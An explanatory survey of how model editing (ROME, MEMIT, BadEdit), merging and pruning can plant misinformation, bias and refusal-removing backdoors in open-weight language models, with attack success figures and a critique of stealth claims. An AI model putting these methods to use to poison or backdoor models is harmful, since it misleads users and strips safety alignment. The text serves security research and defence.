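# Model editing, model merging and pruning as ways to attack large language models

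## How released models are edited, merged and pruned, and where an attacker can step in

Model editing, model merging and pruning change a large language model (LLM) after its release without retraining it. Editing rewrites a few facts or behaviours, merging combines several versions of a model into one, and pruning removes part of a model so that it needs less memory. All three work directly on the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with a copy of those numbers can do this. An attacker can use each method to insert harmful behaviour, or can prepare a model so that the behaviour appears only when an unsuspecting user edits, merges or prunes it.

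### Weights, base models and safety alignment

An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts little by little. Most of the weights are in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), which are arranged in layers that the text passes through in order. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7.61 billion parameters in 28 layers, according to its model card. Most of the research on these attacks uses models of about this size.

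A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download, run and change the checkpoint. Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals can upload them.

The first and longest stage of training, on general text, produces a base model. Qwen advises against using its base models for conversation without further training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, whose product the software adds to an existing matrix. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 128,000. Users share adapters as small separate files or add them permanently to the model's weights.

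Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights that store knowledge such as grammar and geography, so an operation that alters those weights can also weaken the refusals, by accident or on purpose. Work on merging and pruning uses "base model" more loosely than the definition above, to mean whatever model the new version is derived from. That model has often already been through safety alignment.

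### Editing and pruning

Suppose a model still names a former prime minister as the present one. Retraining it to correct one fact would be excessive, and fine-tuning it on a handful of sentences tends to damage other things it knows. Locate-then-edit methods instead find the layers that hold the fact and change their weights by a computed formula, in the simplest case a rank-one change to a single matrix. The edited model has the same architecture and number of weights as the original. Other editing methods leave the weights untouched and store the new knowledge in extra parameters. A defender can easily notice these additions, as Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, so an attacker has good reason to prefer changing the existing weights.

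Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The percentage of weights removed is the sparsity, and 50% is a common target when the user does not plan to retrain the model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software scores every weight for importance, then removes those that score below a threshold. Simple methods score a weight by its size alone. Others also run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see which weights it uses most. Structured pruning removes whole blocks of weights and usually reduces accuracy more than unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. The 2:4 pattern is between the two. It puts two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which some graphics chips can process faster.

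### Merging

Merging needs several models that share a base. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, number by number, leaves a task vector, which contains everything that the fine-tuning changed. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ, where τᵢ = θᵢ − θ(base)

Here θ is a model's full list of weights, τᵢ is the task vector of model i, and λᵢ is its merging coefficient, a number chosen by the person merging the models. Basic merging needs no training or data, and the merged model is no larger or slower than one of the original models.

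The theory of why combining models' weights gives a working model is still incomplete. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, regard a shared starting point as the most important condition. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so models with the same starting point stay in the same basin of the loss (the training error, seen as a landscape over all possible weights), and the points between them are good models too. They give a bound for two such models that have roughly finished training: the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and the double bars measure distance. Models that started from separate random weights lie far apart, and their internal units come in unrelated orders, so plain averaging typically wrecks them. An attacker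 who wants to get a model into a merge therefore has to start from the same base as everyone else, which is not hard when the base is public.

The standard methods differ in how they process the task vectors before adding them. Task Arithmetic applies the formula as it stands. TIES and DARE first remove some entries from each vector so that the changes from different models interfere less. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises TIES as trim, elect and merge: it keeps the largest entries of each vector, decides whether each weight should move up or down, and averages only the entries that agree with that direction. DARE deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

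To illustrate the difference, suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, three fine-tuned versions shift it by +0.06, −0.03 and +0.08, and every coefficient is 0.5.

- Task Arithmetic adds half the sum of the shifts and arrives at 0.555.
- TIES, if all three shifts survive the trimming, discards the negative one, averages the other two and arrives at 0.535.
- DARE, set to delete half of the entries, might strike out the first shift and double the others, which gives 0.55. Another random draw would give another value.

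Merging settings vary as much as merging methods. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) covers merges of up to 12 publicly available fine-tuned checkpoints for each of four base models. The coefficient that scales the task vectors was 1.0 for Task Arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES, which also kept only the largest 10% of entries in each task vector. With these settings, a change an attacker hid in one task vector could reach the merged model at full strength under Task Arithmetic, but at a tenth of its strength or not at all under TIES.

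### How widely people use these operations

On 3 February 2026 Hugging Face held 2,556,240 models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected their metadata and built a family network of 685,139 of them. It contains 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models (versions that hold each weight at lower numerical precision) and 14,455 merges, about 2% of the network. The network has no separate category for edited or pruned models, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

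Even the figure for merges is a lower bound. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for identifying a model's parents from its weights, reports 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there had no documented parent. Uploaders supply this information themselves, and it can be wrong. In September 2024, for example, the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up.

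Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the conversational version of the Qwen model above. Hugging Face listed 3,027 fine-tuned versions of it in late August 2026, according to the page for one derivative, Zwwwwwq's *PERM-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*. That is roughly one merge for every 19 fine-tunes.

People also build new models from derived ones, so a tampered model can reach users who have never heard of its publisher. A user called rombodawg made *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-7b* by merging Qwen's instruct model with its base model using TIES, and claimed that the result beat both, although the benchmarks were still marked as coming soon. By April 2025 other people had used it in 8 further merges and made 10 quantized versions of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model over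 five generations, although only two of the eighteen models derived directly from it had derivatives of their own. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

Pruning's place in this process is less clear. Egashira and colleagues built their attack around vLLM, a widely used program for running LLMs, which they say offers three pruning algorithms (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT). Support for pruned models has since shrunk. The introductory page of the companion tool for shrinking models, Red Hat AI and vLLM Project's *LLM Compressor* (2024), now carries a warning that the tool no longer supports 2:4 sparse compression because it lacked hardware support and was little used. In March 2026, Sayers (2026), one of the project's developers, proposed removing the sparsity tests, which fail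 as a result. According to *int4 Weight Quantization of a 2:4 Sparse Model*, a page in a contributor's copy of the documentation, vLLM itself has also dropped one of the formats for 2:4 models.

In June 2026 vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* still listed SparseGPT among the supported algorithms, and so did Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* in August. Either these official pages are slightly out of date or they use "supported" in a different sense. Perhaps a user can still run the algorithm and set the weights to zero, but can no longer save and run the result in a compact form. Pruning would then save little memory or time. The contributor's copy also describes REAP, a newer pruning method in LLM Compressor for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks. REAP removes the least useful sub-networks whole. vLLM's tools therefore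 still offer pruning, but with less support for the kind that researchers have attacked, which other software can still perform.

### Three positions for an attacker

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a topic. Zhou and colleagues also list sentence structures and writing styles, which are harder to notice. The most damaging backdoors in LLMs switch off safety alignment, so the model refuses a harmful request unless the trigger accompanies it. Some attacks use no trigger, such as when an attacker wants the model to repeat one false claim to everybody.

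The most direct attack is to **publish a tampered model**. The attacker downloads an open-weight model, edits or fine-tunes it, and uploads it under a plausible name. They control every weight and can test the result for as long as they like, but they don't know who will download the model, what system prompt those users will give it, or whether they will fine-tune it further, which might weaken or remove the planted behaviour. The behaviour is in the file from the start, so a tester who tries the right input will see it.

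**Someone who contributes one model to another person's merge** controls much less, because the person doing the merging picks the other models, the method and the coefficients. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the training of one model but doesn't know which models it will be merged with, which merging method will be used, or what checks a hosting platform will run. The earlier MergeBackdoor attack requires control over all the models in the merge, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic. A contributor can aim for a merge-surviving attack, in which one model already behaves harmfully and still does after merging, or a merge-activated attack, in which each model behaves well alone but the merged model behaves harmfully.

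**Someone who publishes a model that turns harmful when the user transforms it** has full control of the model only until release. Egashira and colleagues study a version of this attack that is activated by pruning. The attacker knows the public pruning algorithms and can test the model against them before release, but does not know which algorithm, sparsity or calibration data the user will choose. The model therefore has to turn harmful under any likely choice. The user then activates the attack by pruning the model as part of ordinary maintenance. In earlier work, quantization or fine-tuning was the activating step. Merging can also activate such an attack, but the attacker cannot test the exact merge without knowing the other models. In all these cases, testing the downloaded file offers little protection because the file does not yet show the harmful behaviour.

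### What an attack success rate means

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. This number is hard to interpret on its own. If a backdoored model answers 90% of harmful requests when the trigger is present, the attack has added 10 percentage points if the untampered model already answers 80% of them, but 88 points if it answers only 2%. The tampered model's rate without the trigger matters just as much. A model that answers 85% of harmful requests without the trigger has lost its safety alignment in general, and a routine safety test would show it.

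Chen and colleagues' attack objective has four terms, which cover all the comparisons needed to test a merge-activated backdoor. The attacker's model on its own should refuse harmful requests both with and without the trigger. The merged model should refuse them without the trigger and comply when the trigger is present. A high compliance rate in the last case is impressive only if the other three conditions hold.

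Merging and pruning can weaken refusals even when nobody has attacked the model, so a fair test also merges or prunes an untampered model for comparison. Egashira and colleagues count their attack as successful only if the unpruned model is about as useful and as safe as the original and its attack success rate rises after pruning. They also check how often the unpruned model refuses harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would look safe.

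An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge, the procedure that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The simplest judge is a keyword match, which searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts every answer without one as harmful. It counts gibberish as a success, which is a problem with edited and pruned models because their output can degrade into nonsense. It also misses answers that open with an apology and then comply. Alternatively, a second language model can read the answers. Egashira and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade the answers to 300 harmful requests on a five-point scale, and counted grades of 4 and 5 as successes. Such a judge can recognise an answer that is useless to a criminal, but the result depends on the grading model, its instructions and the cut-off. Counting only the 5s could lower the success rate of the same attack. For attacks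 that aim to get one particular word into the answers, a keyword match is the right test.

The number of test inputs also limits precision. With 300 requests, the margin of sampling error is about 3 points either way for a measured rate of 90%, and nearly 6 for a rate of 50%. A gap of two or three points between two attacks, or between an attack with and without a defence, may therefore be due to chance.

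## Inserting false facts and bias by editing weights

Researchers developed locate-then-edit methods to correct models' mistakes, but the same methods insert falsehoods just as easily. Researchers test them mainly with false statements, because a model is unlikely to have produced those before the edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and warned that people could use it to add misinformation or bias to a model.

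### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". To find where a model stores facts, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each fact. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which usually made the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. If this made the right answer likely again, they took that state to be important for recalling the fact.

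They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from each layer's feed-forward block, which processes every token separately, and little came from attention, which carries information between tokens.

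A feed-forward block contains two matrices. In ROME's account, the first produces the key, a list of numbers that identifies the subject. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce the value, a list of numbers that holds the model's stored information about that subject. ROME changes W in one middle layer.

It needs two things to do so. The first is the subject's key, k, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name. The other is a new value, v, that would make the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by trial and adjustment, with a penalty for changing the model's general idea of what the subject is. It then computes the new matrix in one step:

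W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one.
- v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W gives now. Λ is this gap divided by a single number.
- C summarises the keys that the layer already uses. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are existing keys, and ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, which steers the change away from directions that existing keys use heavily.
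- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a full matrix, so the change has the same shape as W.

This update disturbs the existing pairs of keys and values as little as possible while making W′k exactly equal to v. Multiplying W′ by k confirms the equality, because the denominator of Λ cancels and leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The change has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to find the edited layer.

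### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but a key with two entries is enough to show what an edit does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to produce the value (0, 1).

W currently turns (1, 0) into (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). The change therefore has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding it to W gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

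| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

For any input x, the edit changes the output by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. Here that number is the overlap between x and the edited key, which is 1, 0 and 0.6 for the three inputs. Keys with thousands of entries tend to overlap very little when their subjects are unrelated, so most unrelated answers stay the same. Another Seattle landmark could have a key much closer to the Space Needle's, and the edit would then change its value too. Whether its answer also changes depends on the size of that change and on what later layers do with it.

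The key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the model retrieves the new value for every question about the Space Needle, including questions about its height or architect. The penalty in the search for v limits the damage to those other answers but doesn't rule it out.

Meng and colleagues measured these effects with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with reworded prompts and questions about neighbouring subjects. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one for almost every edited statement and for 96.4% of the reworded prompts. The true answer was still more probable for 75.4% of neighbouring subjects, down from 78.1% before editing. This measure is lenient because the false answer only has to be more probable than the true one, and the model doesn't have to generate it.

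Edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to give a new location for the Space Needle may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark, because it stores the reverse statement separately and changing that takes a second edit.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced as its successor, inserts many at once:

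Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gap for each of them, and C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to come out exactly right, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between new facts and old ones. In the worked example, with C₀ also equal to the identity, MEMIT would make only half the change. The edited key would give (0.5, 0.5), and the related input would move to (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.4).

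MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, and the model then gave the intended answer for 96.7% of them. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row instead, the figure was 21.0%, and the model answered almost no unrelated questions correctly.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT by making up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. The model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse with both methods, although it lost far fewer of its earlier edits with MEMIT.

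*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this damage by multiplying each change Δ by a projection matrix P, which removes every part of the change that would affect a chosen set of existing keys. If K₀ holds those keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edited matrix gives the same values for them as before.

Suppose the editor in the worked example wants to protect the related input (0.6, 0.8). The change can then act only along (0.8, −0.6), because two dimensions leave just one direction perpendicular to the protected input. Leaving aside a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep changes small, the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and it leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But the unrelated input (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, moves to (0.75, 0.25). A real layer has many more dimensions, so the change can use more directions,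 though their number is still limited.

AlphaEdit's guarantee also covers only the sampled keys, which typically come from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Even for those keys it is only approximate, because the method treats directions that they barely use as free to change. After 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. But for neighbouring subjects, the share of cases in which the correct answer was more probable fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit.

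Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper on the models it tested. They found that AlphaEdit stays stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorates after about 5,000, and that its advantage is uneven across newer model families. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusals. An attacker could therefore insert a few thousand false statements into some models, but the models would start getting neighbouring facts wrong well before the method broke down.

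### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* describes the first well-known demonstration. In 2023, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril Security, a French security company, used a single ROME edit to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI, the real developer of GPT-J.

They then ran both versions on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, and the accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, since a test of toxic language would not be expected to include questions about the Moon. It does show that a platform that screened models only with ToxiGen would have accepted this one.

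The demonstration also provides little evidence of how many people such a model would fool. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, visitors to the fake page could read that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that the model spread false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security announced what it had done. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the subject because it was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.

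### False facts and bias in newer models

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack systematically. They attacked Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna, all models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been through safety alignment or instruction training. The three methods were ROME, fine-tuning restricted to one layer, and in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the prompt. In-context editing often had the highest success rates, but it doesn't change the weights, so an attacker can't deliver it by publishing a checkpoint.

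Language models generated the misinformation, and people and other models such as GPT-4 then checked that it was false. Some statements contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others, called long-tail misinformation, use rare technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics.

They asked about each false statement in three ways. For the vaccine claim, the standard question is what vaccines contain, the reworded one asks what people claim they contain, and the third asks about "immunizations" instead. The third kind tests portability, which is whether the edit carries over to other names for the subject or to its implications. The judge counted an answer as a success if its meaning matched the false claim, a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. ROME produced these success rates, in per cent:

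| Model | Common: standard | Common: reworded | Common: portability | Long-tail: standard | Long-tail: reworded | Long-tail: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

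The unedited models gave the false answer to at most 5% of the standard questions, so nearly all of this success comes from the edits. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used about 100 statements of each kind and so has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that common misinformation is easier to insert than long-tail misinformation. For ROME, the difference is mostly in portability, which averages 50% over the five models for common statements and 16% for long-tail ones. The average success rates are closer on standard questions (74% against 65%) and almost identical on reworded questions (49% against 48%). A plausible reason is that a model has learned to connect "vaccines" with "immunizations" from many texts, but few texts connect rare technical terms with their synonyms.

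Success also depends on which method is used on which model. On standard questions about common statements, one-layer fine-tuning reached 78% with Alpaca, compared with 45% for ROME. With the newer Mistral model, fine-tuning reached only 35%, compared with 73% for ROME. This matters little to an attacker who can try both methods before publishing.

The study presents these results as a way to bypass safety alignment, but that description fits misinformation only loosely. An aligned model has no reason to refuse a harmless question about what vaccines contain, so the edit makes the answer wrong without overcoming a refusal.

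To insert bias, Chen, Huang and colleagues used questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. One describes a girl and a boy who are new in a maths class and asks for the gender of the poor performer. They used ROME to edit the model to answer "female". On Llama 3, the share of biased answers rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. The edits sometimes carried over poorly to reworded questions. On the older Mistral model, the share of gender-biased answers rose from 12% to 88% for the standard question, but only from 12% to 24% when the question asked whether the person was male or female.

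A single biased edit also changed answers on other subjects. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, by calculating how often the model made a guess about a person that the information didn't justify. In Llama 3, one gender edit with ROME raised this share from 63.8% to 86.4% for questions about gender, from 29.6% to 51.1% for race and from 59.9% to 76.0% for sexual orientation, averaged over five separate edits. The share hardly changed for disability. Putting the biased sentence in the prompt instead had almost no effect on these scores, so the change to the weights must be responsible.

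It's less clear that the model became more prejudiced. Each edit replaced the answer "unknown" with a definite one, and the bias score counts every definite answer as biased. The edit may have taught the model to stop saying "unknown", whichever group the question was about. An edit that replaced "unknown" with a harmless definite answer would help distinguish this effect from increased prejudice, but the study's main results don't include one. Either way, the model makes unsupported guesses about people far more often than before.

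### Reasoning with a false fact

A false fact does more harm if it also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on it. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model's answer to "What currency do visitors to the Space Needle pay in?" should change to euros. Questions like this are called multi-hop questions because answering them requires combining two or more facts.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests such reasoning after malicious edits. It combines four existing datasets into 968 false statements about common knowledge, 100 about long-tail knowledge, 127 biased statements and 800 cases of unsafe behaviour. It also includes 4,868 multi-hop cases, of which 3,000 start from invented facts and 1,868 from real changes in the world. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit a model but not retrain it.

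The edits were tested on models that included Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For single-hop questions, the metrics were how often the edit succeeded, how often it carried over to related questions, and locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. For multi-hop questions, the metrics were how often the model recalled the edited fact and how often it reached the conclusion that follows from it. All figures below are percentages.

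| Model and method | Edit success | Portability | Locality | Edited fact recalled (multi-hop set) | Multi-hop answer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 100 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 92.0 | 15.0 → 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 87.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 86.1 | 21.5 → 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 89.6 | 56.0 | 43.8 | 85.6 | 20.3 → 21.5 |
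| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 99.4 | 56.0 | 41.5 | 98.9 | 16.7 → 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 99.3 | 56.2 | 42.3 | 99.7 | 15.3 → 16.1 |

The models repeated the false fact almost every time but hardly ever reasoned from it. Llama 3 recalled every fact that ROME inserted, but the share of multi-hop questions it answered consistently with those facts rose by only about 5 percentage points. The increase was this small even though a case counted as a success if the model got any one of several wordings right.

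ROME's edits may fail on multi-hop questions because ROME stores the new value under the key that the model computes when it reads the subject's name. In such a question, the model may have to work out the subject partway through its reasoning, without the name appearing in the text, and might then look up the old fact somewhere else. Meng, Bau and colleagues' finding that edits work in only one direction also supports this explanation.

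Edits that matched real changes in the world worked better than edits that inserted invented facts. With ROME, Llama 3 answered 45.6% of those multi-hop questions as intended for real changes, against 21.0% for invented facts. With fine-tuning, the figures were 72.7% and 36.7%. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to plausibility, but they give no scores from before the edits for the real changes, and Llama 3 may already have known some of the newer facts.

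On multi-hop questions about invented facts, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in the benchmark, at about 70%. In those tests the attacker put the false facts in the model's context and changed no weights. The results show that capable models reason well from what they read, which matters for attacks on prompts and search results. The largest model whose weights these attackers edited has 8 billion parameters, so it remains an open question whether the much larger open-weight models now available would reason well from a fact planted in their weights.

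### Is an edit hard to notice?

Both studies base their claim that malicious edits are stealthy on four general benchmarks. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that one ROME edit with misinformation changed Llama 3's score from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, which tests general knowledge. Scores for arithmetic and for judging whether one sentence follows from another stayed within a tenth of a point. Edits that corrected mistakes had similar effects, so these scores can't be used to tell malicious edits from well-meant ones.

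Mao and colleagues report much the same after five edits. Their scores for biased edits to Llama 3 match those of Chen, Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, including the margins, so these scores aren't independent confirmation. The arithmetic score before any edit, 99.6%, is also surprisingly high for a model of this size, which suggests that the test was too easy to reveal much.

A benchmark's total score would probably barely change even if one of its questions asked about the edited fact. In a test with 1,000 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can tell from the total whether a model gets one fact wrong by accident or because somebody edited it to.

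Well-chosen tests can reveal changes that general benchmarks miss. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' study, single biased edits with ROME left Llama 3's BoolQ score almost unchanged, at 62.0% on average. Yet a single gender edit raised the gender bias score by more than 22 points, which an ordinary fairness test would reveal. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, ROME changed more than half of the supposedly unrelated answers that the locality test checks on Llama 3, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that edits have limited side effects.

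AlphaEdit's results show that the measured side effects of editing depend heavily on the test questions. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 from each of two datasets. The score for avoiding side effects fell by more than 21 points on CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects, but rose slightly on zsRE, which tests randomly chosen unrelated facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already warned that zsRE isn't a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to spill over to related subjects.

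The edits in this section have no trigger, unlike edits that plant a backdoor, so a person who suspects a particular falsehood can find it quickly. If an edit changes what the model says about vaccine ingredients, anyone who asks what vaccines contain has a good chance of seeing the false answer. But the tester has to guess which subject the attacker chose. A platform could check likely targets, such as vaccines, elections and well-known public figures, and compare each answer with the original model's instead of comparing total scores, but it could not check every technical term in chemistry or medicine.

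Few users would see a false claim about those obscure subjects, and because edits to them also generalise least, the claim would often disappear when somebody used a synonym. An attacker could try to make it more consistent by also editing the synonyms, the reverse statements and the conclusions that follow from it, but each extra edit risks disturbing neighbouring facts. None of these studies tested whether a coordinated set of edits would be more convincing or just easier to detect.

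## Inserting backdoors and removing refusals by editing weights

A backdoor has to stay hidden until its trigger appears, unlike a false fact inserted by editing, which comes up whenever anybody asks about its subject. Zhou and colleagues observe that most backdoor attacks on LLMs poison the training or fine-tuning data. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples, replaces their correct answers with the ones the attacker wants, and trains the model on the result. Editing can produce the same behaviour without training, because it already ties a change to a particular input.

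### The trigger as a key

*BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) was the first paper to treat a backdoor as a piece of knowledge to edit. It uses the model's internal representation of the trigger as the key, where ROME uses the subject of a fact. The value is chosen to make the attacker's output as likely as possible. The edit links the key to the value in the feed-forward matrices of a few layers.

A trigger is harder to edit into a model than a fact because it has to work in any text. By the middle layers, a word's representation also depends on the words before it, so the same trigger has a different key in a film review than in a news report. These keys may be too different for a backdoor made from one sentence to work in another.

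Li, Li and colleagues therefore take a separate key and value from each of about 15 example texts that contain the trigger. To protect the model's ordinary behaviour on the task, they compute a second edit from the same texts without the trigger, paired with the correct answers. Each edit uses essentially the same formula as MEMIT, and BadEdit adds the two together.

### BadEdit's results

The researchers tested BadEdit on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four tasks. Depending on the task, the trigger was meant to make the model call a film review negative, file a news story under sports, give "Hungarian" as a person's mother tongue, or express a negative opinion on any topic. The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of test inputs in the first three tasks and on 96% to 97% in the fourth. The original models produced the attacker's intended output at most 0.1% of the time in the first three tasks and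 5% to 7% of the time in the fourth.

The edits barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.7% to 92.6%. Without such examples, GPT-2 XL scored 57.8% both before and after the edit, but this is weak evidence because guessing between two labels would score about 50%.

The backdoor also survived further training. After fine-tuning on the whole clean training set, the trigger still worked on 100% of film reviews and 99.9% of news stories in GPT-2 XL, and on 89% and 85% in GPT-J. Clean training texts don't contain such a rare trigger, so fine-tuning on them is unlikely to change the model's response to it much. Backdoors planted by poisoned fine-tuning worked on at most 44% of inputs after the same clean fine-tuning, but the researchers had planted them with only 15 examples, too few for some of them to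 work well even before that.

### Data, time and weights compared with fine-tuning

Li, Li and colleagues also compared BadEdit with fine-tuning on all 67,349 film reviews in the dataset, half of them poisoned. The last column below gives the share of exact answers on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test unrelated to the backdoor. The untampered models scored 44.5% (GPT-2 XL) and 55.6% (GPT-J).

| Model and method | Examples | Time | Weights it can change | Success on film reviews | CoQA afterwards |
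|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 67,349 | 130 minutes | 1.5 billion | 99.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, BadEdit | 15 | 2 minutes | 31 million | 100% | 44.3% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67,349 | 270 minutes | 6 billion | 99.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-J, BadEdit | 15 | 6 minutes | 200 million | 100% | 55.5% |

Fine-tuning needs less data than the table suggests. With 1,500 examples, it reached 97% on GPT-2 XL in half an hour. Performance on the unrelated test still fell by almost as much, though a more careful fine-tuning recipe might have prevented this.

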